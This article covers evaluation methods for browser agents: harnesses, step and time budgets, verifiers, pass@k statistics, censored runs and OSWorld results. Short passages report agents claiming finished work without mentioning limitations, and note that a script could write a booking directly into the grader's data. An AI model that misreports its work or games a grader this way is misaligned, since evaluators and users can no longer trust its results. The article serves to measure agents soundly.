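# Evaluating browser agents under step and time limits without privileged page access

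## How a browser agent is run and scored

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser, such as booking a room, filling in a spreadsheet or finding which shop has an item in stock. It receives a view of the current page, returns an action such as a click or typed text, and repeats this with the updated page until the task ends. Researchers compare browser agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for judging success. An agent's score depends partly on how many actions it could take, how long it could run, what it could read and how many tries counted. If two research groups set these conditions differently, the agent with the higher score may not be the better one.

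Every test of a browser agent has four parts. The model is the neural network that receives the instruction and the view of the page and writes the next action. The harness is the software that collects the model's input, carries out its actions and enforces the step and time limits. The browser runs the website. The verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The score measures the model and harness together, even when people report it under the model's name alone.

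### One task from start to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents edit Excel, Word and PowerPoint files on the web. In one small task, a spreadsheet lists figures for paper, ink and tape in May and June. Only the May column has a total, and the agent has to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save.

An episode is one attempt at one task. It begins with a reset. The file has to start with C5 empty, because an earlier agent's answer might still be there. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built their own copies of a shop, a forum and other sites and packaged each with its data, so evaluators can delete a used copy and start a clean one in at most a minute or so. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, restore the starting data before every task, because changes from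 one task can otherwise spoil the next. Evaluators can't reset a live website, whose pages and prices change between runs.

The harness then sends the model the instruction and an observation, which here is a screenshot of the sheet. The model returns a tool call (a structured request that the harness can execute) to click at (210, 237). The harness clicks and the page changes. The model's next call types 200 and presses Enter, and a third call, named "finish", ends the episode. A grading program that doesn't use a model then checks that C5 in the saved file shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

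The record of a run is called its trajectory. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where each o is an observation and each a is the action taken between two observations. Harnesses differ in how much of this record they pass to the model at each call. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) kept all of the model's earlier thoughts and actions but only the three latest observations, because a long history of old pages may confuse the agent.

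An episode can end because the agent declares the task done, the agent gives up, or the harness cuts it off. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop and web tasks, gives agents the command DONE for the first case and FAIL for the second. Thirty of its 369 tasks are impossible, and FAIL is the right answer to them. The prompt's wording about giving up can alone change a score. Zhou and colleagues at first instructed the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When they deleted that instruction, its success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

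An agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence of success. Artificial Analysis examined 400 finished attempts that had lost points, and in 349 the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. A separate verifier therefore has to judge success, and the kind of verifier depends on the task. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on copies of well-known sites. For tasks that change something, such as rebooking a place in London and messaging the landlord about the earlier stay, a program compares the site's stored data before and after the episode. For tasks that ask for information, a model grades the answer against a rubric. Kerboua and colleagues combine methods when a criterion has no single unambiguous result. A program checks first, then a set of pattern rules, and a model judge makes the final decision, so that a correct but unexpected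 solution can still pass.

Verifiers make mistakes too. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues had people audit 120 episodes, their model judge was right on 92.2% of task outcomes and their programmed checks on 88.9%. Errors of that size can hide a gap of a few points between two agents, unless they affect both equally.

### What the agent can read

A screenshot is a picture of the page as a person would see it. To click a button, the model has to find it in the picture and give its coordinates. The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's internal tree of the page's elements, and it can hold text and data that never appear on the screen. The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the DOM made for assistive software such as screen readers. It lists each relevant element with its role (a link, say), its text and its properties. With such a tree, the agent can select an element without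 giving coordinates. In WebArena, every element has a number, and the model clicks "Add to Cart" by writing "click [1582]".

Xie and colleagues found that the raw accessibility tree of a desktop ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so they reduced it to a table of each element's tag, name, text, position and size. This filtering is another part of the harness that the agent doesn't choose.

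Many harnesses combine picture and tree by drawing numbered boxes over the screenshot, a technique known as Set-of-Marks. The model then names a number instead of a position. This method relies on page data as well as the image. In WebVoyager, a script reads the page's elements to place the boxes, and the harness also passes on each element's type and text, sometimes with a label written for screen readers. An agent described as working "from screenshots" may therefore be using page data too, so it helps to check whether the screenshots had numbers on them.

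Agents built on the same harness can receive different information about a page. *CogArena* (2026), which runs agents through psychology experiments, used the open-source harness Browser-Use and gave the model a screenshot and a text list of everything it could click or type into. Artificial Analysis also built its tools on Browser-Use, but gave the model no accessibility tree and no text from inside the document. The page source would not have shown the spreadsheet's grid anyway, because Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image.

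### What counts as a step

A step is one unit of interaction as the harness counts it, usually one model turn or one tool call, so the same actions can count as different numbers of steps. In the spreadsheet task, the agent clicked once, typed three digits and pressed Enter. That is five physical inputs, but the agent used three tool calls, including "finish". Artificial Analysis also supplies a "batch" tool that runs several browser actions in one call. With it, the agent could have combined the click and the typing, for a total of two calls.

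Other harnesses bundle several operations into one step in different ways. In OSWorld, an action is a piece of Python code, which may contain a loop that presses a key many times. WebVoyager's "input" action selects a text box, deletes its contents and types new text in one step. An action that fails with an error also uses up a step in WebVoyager. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering software, defines a turn as one model call that returns the agent's next "actions", which suggests that a turn can include more than one. *CogArena* allowed five actions per step, so its limit of 500 steps permitted up to 2,500 actions.

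Bundling several actions into one step saves model calls, but the agent then acts without seeing the page between actions. It also makes step counts hard to compare. *ComponentBench* (2026), which compares agents' step counts with those of people, notes that one Browser-Use step can contain up to four basic actions, so its figures for that harness are optimistic.

### The four rules of a protocol

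A protocol for comparing browser agents needs a limit on effort, a limit on access, a rule about attempts and a log.

Each attempt has a step budget, which caps the number of steps, and a wall-clock budget, which caps the real time. Without them, an agent could score higher by exploring and retrying for longer. Both are needed because a step budget alone doesn't limit how long the model takes before each step, and a time budget alone favours agents running on faster servers. Scores are also directly comparable only when their limits use the same units. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several sites, gave its Browser-Use agents 50 steps and its human testers one hour, and sensibly uses the human result to gauge task difficulty rather than to compare people with agents.

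The limit on access rules out privileged access, meaning information or controls that the agent is not supposed to have, such as hidden labels or the grader's data. Without this limit, an agent that reads the answer from the page's code could rank above one that has to find it on the screen. The strictest version allows only native GUI actions (pointer and keyboard input by screen position), with no code or element numbers. Garg and colleagues left access open in REAL so that systems with very different designs could take part, and an agent may run any script inside the page. The grader reads data that the browser stores for the site, and scripts can write to the same data, so an agent could in principle record a booking without using the booking form.

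Scoring only one attempt per task stops a developer from running an agent five times and reporting the best result. This score is usually called pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks.

Logged step counts and durations can show differences in effort between agents with equal scores. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 98% on the office tasks, but took an estimated 1.9 and 7.8 minutes per task, respectively. Artificial Analysis estimated these times by dividing the number of tokens each model wrote by its writing speed. Readers can also use a log to check whether a limit affected the results. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which compares agents on ordinary and deliberately altered versions of the same tasks, reports that its cap of 40 actions ended 27 of 3,114 runs (0.87%) in each condition.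 The cap can therefore explain very little of the difference between the conditions.

### From a timer to step caps

Time limits came before step limits. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform where agents did web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions, and stored the traffic of real websites so that others could repeat the tests offline. MiniWoB, a collection of miniature web pages from the same project, put a timer on each task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward*, part of the documentation for the successor MiniWoB++, the original scoring scaled any positive reward by the time left, so a slow agent earned less for the same correct click. In an example from the foundation's *Basic Usage*, the agent presses a button marked ONE after two seconds and earns about 0.8 points out of 1, which fits a ten-second timer. Most publications, however,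 used a plain success-or-failure reward without the time penalty.

The benchmarks that followed for language models set their limits in steps. WebArena allowed 30 state transitions, and its harness also stopped an agent that repeated the same action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row. WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, allowed 15 steps, as did OSWorld. Xie and colleagues, who built OSWorld, chose that limit by rule of thumb and judged it enough for most tasks, though many of the tasks took their human testers 900 seconds or more.

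The scores from those years are now out of date. The best agent scored 14.41% on WebArena, compared with 78.24% for people, and the best on OSWorld scored 12.24%, compared with 72.36% for people. WebVoyager's agent scored 59.1% on its own tasks. The limits have since increased, and several benchmarks from 2026 limit time as well as steps.

| Benchmark | Limit per attempt | What one step may hold |
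|---|---|---|
| WebArena (2023), Zhou and colleagues | 30 state transitions | one action |
| WebVoyager (2024), He and colleagues | 15 steps | one action, some of them composite |
| OSWorld (2024), Xie and colleagues | 15 steps | a piece of code, loops included |
| *CogArena* (2026) | 500 steps and 30 minutes | up to five actions |
| *EngiWorld* (2026), tasks on screen | 200 turns and 5 hours | one model call |
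| Office tasks (2026), Artificial Analysis | 120 turns for most tasks, and 2 hours | one call, which may be a batch |

### Browser benchmarks in late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest agents were scoring near the maximum on many of these tests. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% on the 52 office tasks using only screenshots. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder but found none that was fair and still separated the top models on browser use. It also describes other public browser benchmarks as nearly saturated for frontier models.

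XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the home page of the OSWorld benchmark, announces a repaired edition in July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It also allows evaluators to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so a score may cover 361 or 369 tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on a version that checks subgoals along the way. OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for improvement. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents' speed and cost, reports 59.9% for one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $2.91 a task.

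WebArena-Pro is also far from saturated. Its best agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of its 300 tasks, 79 of which require audio or video. The strongest entries in the benchmark's "Generic Agent" category reached 30.3%, but they used different models, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the harness. The 62.3% is also not directly comparable to the 98% for office work, because Kerboua and colleagues count a task only if the agent meets every criterion, whereas Artificial Analysis averages partial credit.

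## What the scores mean: definitions and arithmetic

WebVoyager's agent scored 59.1% under a limit of 15 steps. It might have scored higher with 30 steps, but the 59.1% doesn't show by how much. The same is true of any benchmark score, because each is measured under one set of limits.

### Success as a function of the limits

Let N be the number of steps an agent needs to complete a task correctly and W the number of seconds, with both infinite if it would never succeed. Success under limits is then

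S(b, t) = P(N ≤ b and W ≤ t),

the probability that a single attempt succeeds within b steps and t seconds, averaged over the benchmark's tasks.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) defines N in nearly the same way, as the first interaction after which a verifier confirms success. Most browser benchmarks check only once, after the agent has stopped, so their N is the step at which the agent ends the episode with the task correctly done. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended checking this way for agents that navigate buildings. The agent has to signal "DONE", and only its position at that moment counts. Otherwise an agent could pass by stumbling across the goal without recognising it.

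S depends on b and t, and never falls as either limit grows. A benchmark score estimates S for one choice of b and t. WebVoyager's 59.1% is an estimate at 15 steps, and a success rate on EngiWorld's on-screen tasks is an estimate at 200 turns and 18,000 seconds.

A single surface describes an agent only if the agent behaves the same under every limit. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) reports a case where behavior changed with the limit, using agents that look up facts in a stored memory. It took the runs in which an agent had made exactly two lookups under a low step limit and repeated them with a limit of six steps. With the model Qwen3-8B, the share of runs that gave a wrong answer within two lookups fell from 38.48% to 9.55%, but 37.65% of runs went past two lookups. Correct final answers rose by only 1.71 percentage points, because the higher limit had mostly turned quick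 wrong answers into longer searches. An evaluator who runs an agent for 100 steps and counts what it had solved by step 15 may therefore get a different number from one who stops it at step 15, especially if the agent knows its limit.

### An invented example with two agents

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. All the numbers here are invented. Agent A takes 4 seconds a step and has solved 40 tasks by step 15, 47 by step 30, 50 by step 50 and 52 by step 100. Agent B takes 20 seconds a step, perhaps because its model reasons for longer, and has solved 30, 45, 55 and 65 tasks by the same steps. Neither agent changes its behaviour when the limits change.

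| Limits per attempt (invented data) | A solves | B solves | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 40 | 30 | A |
| 30 steps | 47 | 45 | A |
| 50 steps | 50 | 55 | B |
| 100 steps | 52 | 65 | B |
| 100 steps and 600 seconds | 52 | 45 | A |
| 100 steps and 1,000 seconds | 52 | 55 | B |

A scores higher than B at 15 steps, but B scores higher at 100. When the evaluator adds a 600-second limit to the 100 steps, A leads again. A needs at most 400 seconds for 100 steps, so its score stays the same, while B has time for only 30 steps and completes 45 tasks instead of 65.

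All six rows correctly describe the same two agents. A is the better choice for someone who needs each task finished within ten minutes, and B is better for someone who can leave the work running overnight. But if faster servers cut B's steps to 6 seconds, B would fit all 100 steps into the 600 seconds and win by 65 to 52 with the same model.

### Several attempts at the same task

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a language model's output is partly random. The agent therefore has a probability of success on each task, called pass@1, which evaluators estimate by resetting the task and running it repeatedly. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate is c/n, so three successes in five attempts give 0.6.

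The same attempts can also show how often an agent succeeds at least once in k tries (pass@k) and how often it succeeds every time (pass^k). Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the usual estimator of pass@k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and its matching estimator. For one task they are

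pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. As with pass@1, the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks.

When k is 2, the five attempts of the agent with three successes form ten pairs. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3.

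Putting the observed rate of 0.6 straight into the formulas for independent tries gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2, but both estimates are biased. Chen and colleagues show this for pass@k. The formula treats attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failed attempt can come up twice and double failures look too common. Double successes look too common for the same reason, which inflates pass^k, sometimes by a lot. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, reports both the biased and unbiased estimates of pass^k. For a task with 16 successes in 20 attempts and k = 8, the biased estimate is 16.8% and the unbiased one is 10.2%.

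Both estimators treat the n attempts as interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

Pass@1 alone doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. One agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the other half, while a second has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five attempts, the first agent still has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%, but the second has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

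Real agents fall between these extremes. *τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues) reports a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on its shop tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks quite reliably. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran a browser agent five times on each of 4,000 puzzles, with a cap of 15 steps, and reports a pass@1 of 70.5% and a pass@5 of 86.0%. If every puzzle had the same 70.5% chance of success, pass@5 would be 99.8%. The agent failed all five attempts on about 560 puzzles, and more retries would probably not have solved many of them.

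Whether pass@k or pass^k is more useful depends on whether someone can tell good attempts from bad ones. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k attempts. Their best code-writing model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. Choosing from 100 samples per problem raised this to 77.5% with the tests and 44.5% with the model's own confidence. Browser agent users seldom have such an oracle, and a failed attempt may already have paid for something or sent a message, so pass@1 and pass^k describe the agent better for such work. Pass@k is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all.

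The choice of k can also change a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical case in which one model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Their pass@1 scores are 53% and 13%, but at k = 20 the second model leads by 84% to 67% because the first almost never solves the hardest problem. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents played browser games with about 120 levels in total. GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 67% to 63% at pass@5, trailed by 75% to 76% at pass@10 and led again at pass@20. One percentage point is about one level here, so the reversal at pass@10 may well be due to chance.

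### Runs that end at the limit

Step counts are harder to average than success rates because runs that hit the step cap make the average depend on the cap. Suppose an agent needs 10, 20 and 40 steps for three tasks and never solves a fourth. With a cap of 50, its log shows 10, 20, 40 and 50 steps, an average of 30. With a cap of 100, the log shows 10, 20, 40 and 100 steps, an average of 42.5, which is 42% higher even though the agent hasn't changed.

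Statisticians call the fourth run censored. We know from its log that the task would have taken more than 50 steps, but not how many more. For such runs, Lotan and colleagues record the smaller of N and the cap, along with a flag for whether the agent succeeded. Without the flag, a success on exactly step 50 would look the same as a run that the harness cut off there.

Averaging only the successful runs gives 23.3 steps under either cap, but it can make a weaker agent look more efficient. An agent that solves only the 10-step task averages 10 steps, less than half as many, although it did no better on that task and failed the other two. A tight cap can also make a single agent look more efficient. Under a cap of 30, the original agent solves only the two shorter tasks, and its successes average 15 steps.

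Failures that the agent causes need different treatment. If it submits a wrong answer at step 5, the evaluator knows that the attempt failed, and including a 5 in the average would make a fast mistake look efficient. That attempt therefore counts as never solved in calculating N. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates causes of stopping in a similar way. It treats a run that reaches its step budget as censored because the harness fixed the budget in advance. It excludes runs that ended because the software could not parse the model's output, since a parsing failure can be a sign that the run was going badly.

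A wall-clock limit can cause the same problem for step counts. If a model spends more time reasoning on confusing pages, it will run out of time after fewer steps on the tasks that need more steps. An analyst then can't treat the cut-off as unrelated to the task's difficulty.

Censored runs, which a limit cuts off before they finish, sometimes account for most of an agent's failures. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) varied the step and token limits of two models over repeated runs of 30 problems. For nemotron-3-ultra, 59 of 71 failures were runs that reached a limit, so its score depended mainly on whether it finished rather than on whether its finished answers were right.

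The most informative remedy is to plot the share of tasks solved by each step or second. For the four tasks above, the curve rises to 25% at step 10, 50% at step 20 and 75% at step 40, then stays at 75% whether the cap is 50 or 100 steps. The curve is a slice through the surface S. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for reporting curves of success against deadline, along with the computing limits and hardware used to produce them.

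A Kaplan–Meier curve can combine runs that have different cut-offs. At each step, it uses only the runs still under observation to estimate how many finish there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used this method for episodes of up to 20 steps, measuring when an agent first decided to claim, which ended the episode. It also reported the area under the curve up to step 20, called the restricted mean. In the four-task example, the restricted mean up to step 50 is 30, the same average as before. That average is a fair summary if it is reported with the cap and every agent compared had the same cap.

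A median is simpler and less sensitive to the cap. The middle two of the four tasks took 20 and 40 steps, so the median is 30 under both caps. It can be calculated only if the agent solves more than half of its tasks; otherwise the evaluator knows only that the median lies beyond the cap. *MorpheusAI* (2026), a study of agents that build simulations of living tissue, usefully reports both the median run time and the number of runs that reached the four-hour limit. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the median was 70 minutes, and 4 of 225 runs reached the limit. With so few censored runs, a longer limit would barely have changed the median.

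An evaluator can also compare two agents' efficiency on only the tasks that both solved. The agent that solved just the 10-step task then has no advantage, since both agents took 10 steps on it. But this comparison does not cover harder tasks, and adding weaker agents shrinks the shared set, so the evaluator should also report success rates.

Evaluators can also remove the limits. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can estimate their own running time, dropped the time caps and budgets of 18 benchmarks so that the agents would determine how long they worked. This avoids most censoring, but an agent that never gives up can become very expensive. A cheaper check is to repeat only the tasks on which an agent reached its cap. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical research tasks, did this for three agents and 24 tasks, raising the cap from 40 messages to 80. The longer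 conversations also required a longer time limit and more room for text in the model's input, so the experiment changed more than one limit. In addition, runs that reach a cap are partly the unlucky ones, and some would do better on a second try under the old cap. Repeating them under both caps would separate the effect of luck from that of the higher cap.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. In the four-task example, this is 120/3 = 40 steps per success under the cap of 50 and 170/3 ≈ 57 under the cap of 100. Both figures are correct, since an operator who lets hopeless runs continue longer spends more, but the figure means little without the cap. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends reporting monetary cost in dollars with a published price list, because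 token counts aren't comparable across models.

### Scores that merge success with speed

Some benchmarks combine success and efficiency in one number. The best-known example comes from robot navigation, where Anderson and colleagues recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL. Each episode scores

s × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and p is the length of the path that the agent took. SPL is the average over episodes. On a website, the smallest number of steps that completes the task can take the place of ℓ, and *OSWorld-Human* (2025) weights desktop agents' successes by human step counts in a similar way.

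Anderson and colleagues wanted a single main measure that was easy to interpret and that research groups could agree on. A merged score also prevents an agent from rising in a ranking through long, aimless exploration. It handles censored runs well too, because a run that ends without solving the task scores 0 whatever its length. Suppose the shortest solutions to the three solved tasks above take 10, 10 and 20 steps. The agent took 10, 20 and 40 steps, so it scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on them, and 0 on the task it never solves. Its SPL is the average of these four scores, which is 0.5 whether the cap is 50 or 100 steps.

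A drawback of SPL is that very different agents can get the same score. In examples from Anderson and colleagues, an agent that succeeds in half of its episodes by the best possible path has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but takes a path twice as long as the best one. Most people who want a form filled in would prefer the agent that always succeeds.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a later set of recommendations for navigation tests, lists further problems with SPL. The score varies a lot between samples because each episode's success is all or nothing. It also shouldn't be used to compare sets of tasks with different path lengths, since an error lowers the score more when the shortest path is short. On a website, one unnecessary click reduces the score from 1 to 0.67 if the shortest solution takes two clicks, but only to 0.95 if it takes twenty.

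SPL also doesn't count effort that adds no path length, such as a robot turning on the spot. The browser equivalent is a model that takes two minutes to choose each click. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) argues that the shortest path is often not the fastest and uses time instead of distance. This counts long pauses, but it also makes the score depend on server speed.

A time-decaying reward combines success and speed more simply. If a task has a limit of L seconds and the agent succeeds after w seconds, it earns 1 − w/L, as in the original MiniWoB reward. Unlike SPL, this reward depends on the time limit even if the agent behaves identically, so a success after 60 seconds earns 0.5 under a two-minute limit and 0.9 under a ten-minute limit. Different agents can tie under this metric too, since one that solves half of its tasks in a tenth of the time allowed averages 0.45, as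 does one that solves 90% of them in half the time.

The reward is more useful for training, because an agent that earns more for finishing early learns to work faster. For this reason, *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) reduced positive rewards on MiniWoB++ according to the number of steps, but it counted success separately as 0 or 1. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) reported scores on the same tasks without reducing them for time. The Farama Foundation's software still applies the original time-scaled reward by default, so readers have to check which kind of score they are reading.

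Merging success and effort into one score makes most sense when speed is part of the task. If a countdown link disappears before the agent clicks it, the agent has failed for any user. For such tasks, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* proposes a score that counts chances to act instead of seconds. If a link stays on the page for five observations and the agent clicks it on the second, the agent scores (5 − 2 + 1)/5 = 0.8, whatever hardware it runs on. For ordinary tasks, separate figures for success and effort are better, and readers can combine them to suit their needs. Anderson and colleagues themselves encouraged researchers to publish other measures alongside SPL, such as a curve of success against relative path length.

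### Error bars and paired comparisons

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its designers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger set, so that a score is an estimate with a standard error. If an agent solves a fraction p of n tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 SE to p + 1.96 SE. In the invented example, A solves 52 of 100 tasks at 100 steps. Its standard error is 5.0 percentage points and its interval runs from 42% to 62%.

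The simplest way to calculate the standard error of the difference between two agents is to combine their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). At 100 steps, B leads by 13 points and the combined standard error is 6.9, so the interval runs from −0.5 to 26.5 points. Because the interval just includes zero, B's lead could be chance by this calculation.

This wastes information, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Tasks that are easy for both or hard for both provide little evidence about which agent is better. Suppose both solved 45 of the 100 tasks, A alone solved 7, B alone solved 20 and neither solved 28. For each task, the evaluator subtracts A's result from B's, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and then calculates the standard error of these 100 differences. It is 5.1 points, so the interval for B's lead runs from about 3 to 23 points and excludes zero. Miller calls this reduction in uncertainty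 "free", since it needs no additional runs. It does require results for each task, which a published average doesn't contain.

McNemar's exact test addresses the same question using only the 27 tasks on which the agents disagreed. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 7 would then have a probability of about 0.019. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* used this test to compare nemotron-3-ultra's results under different limits. One of its five comparisons gave a probability of 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, making five comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance. After a standard correction for this, which lowers the threshold to 0.01, the effect was no longer significant.

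It takes many tasks to show that a small gap between agents isn't due to chance. A leads B by 47 to 45 at 30 steps, and an unpaired comparison would need nearly 4,800 tasks before the confidence interval for a gap of that size excluded zero. 100 tasks are also too few to establish A's 7-point lead under the 600-second limit. The rankings in this invented example are exact for those 100 tasks, but only some of them would support a claim about new tasks.

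Repeating each task averages out the agent's own variation, which can exceed the published gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations. Repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only these tasks. In Miller's worked case, with task difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks therefore give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 500 different tasks. With repeated attempts, the standard error must be calculated from the 100 task averages.

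Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 50 tasks use the same copy of a shopping site, an agent that misreads its menu may fail many of them. A clustered standard error accounts for this. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the simple one on a reading test with several questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

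Researchers disagree about how far to trust the simple formula on small benchmarks. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success rates and checked how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple "95%" interval contained it 92.5% of the time, a modest error, but it did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely. Standard software includes both, so there is little reason to use the simple formula for a benchmark of 50 tasks.

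### When an agent solves nothing, or everything

The simple formula for the standard error fails when an agent solves none or all of the tasks. If it solves 0 of 30, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, even though 30 failures don't prove that the agent could never succeed.

A better bound is the highest true success rate at which 30 failures in a row would still be plausible. An agent with success rate p fails all n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound at 95% confidence of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 tasks. The approximation 3/n, known as the rule of three, gives 10%. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects they haven't observed, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives an expression that also works at other confidence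 levels. At 99% confidence, the 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the bound for 30 tasks rises to 14%. These bounds are one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, about 11% by the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

The same calculation works in reverse for an agent that solves every task, which matters now that scores on several browser benchmarks are close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis' office benchmark has 52 tasks, and an agent that solves all of them could still have a true success rate as low as about 94%. Two agents with perfect scores could therefore differ by several percentage points on new tasks of the same kind.

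The medical guidance also covers how long researchers followed their patients, since a side effect may appear only later. Step and time limits matter for agents in the same way. If an agent solves none of 30 tasks in 15 steps, the 9.5% is an upper bound on S at 15 steps, and the agent might still solve most of those tasks in 50 steps.

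## Experiments that change the step limit

To measure how much a step limit affects a score, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks under several limits. The largest set of such runs comes from OSWorld, which originally had a limit of 15 steps.

### OSWorld at 15, 50 and 100 steps

XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, tested a range of agents on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired edition of July 2025. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the lab ran each model under different step limits, using up to 50 cloud computers at once. Developers who want a verified score let the lab run their agent or, if they belong to a trusted institution, share the agent's trajectories. The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the lab's results table kept by a company that makes its own computer-use agent.

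| Agent (all from 2025) | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B (preview) | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 24.3% | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
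| AutoGLM-OS-9B (September version) | 46.9% | 48.0% | not listed |

Twelve models that worked without an accessibility tree or code have scores at 15, 50 and 100 steps. All twelve did better with 50 steps than with 15, by 6 points on average. Going from 50 to 100 steps added only 0.7 points on average. Seven models improved, five got worse, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 gained more than three points.

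Most of these scores come from a single run on about 361 tasks. Under the unpaired formula, scores near 50% must differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 15.2 points from 15 to 50 steps is well above that threshold, but its further gain of 4.8 points from 50 to 100 steps falls below it. The threshold is lower for o3 because its scores are further from 50%. Its gain of 8.1 points from 15 to 50 steps exceeds it, and its further gain of 5.8 points almost exactly equals it. Claude 4 Sonnet's loss of 2.5 points between 50 and 100 steps could easily be due to chance. Xie and colleagues publish the trajectories of all verified runs, so anyone could make the more sensitive paired comparison.

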